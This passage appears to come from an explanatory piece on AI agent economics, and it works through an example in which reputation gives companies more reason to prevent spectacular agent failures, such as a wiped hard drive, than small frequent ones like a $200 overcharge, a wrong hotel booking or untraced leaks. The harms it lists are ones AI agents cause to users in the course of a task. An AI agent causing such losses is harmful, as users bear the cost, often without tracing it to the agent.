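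How strongly reputation motivates companies to prevent failures depends on how many customers each failure drives away. In the example, the unseen feature prevents 5,000 losses a year for $500,000, or $100 each. At a margin of $10 a year per user, the feature would pay for itself through reputation alone if each loss led ten people to leave for a year. A wiped hard drive that makes the news could easily lead far more than ten to leave. A $200 overcharge that one user notices might not drive away even that user, since only 14% of the people Blackbox surveyed said they would stop using an agent that had booked the wrong hotel. Reputation gives companies a much stronger reason to prevent spectacular failures than to prevent small, frequent losses or leaks that nobody traces back to the agent.
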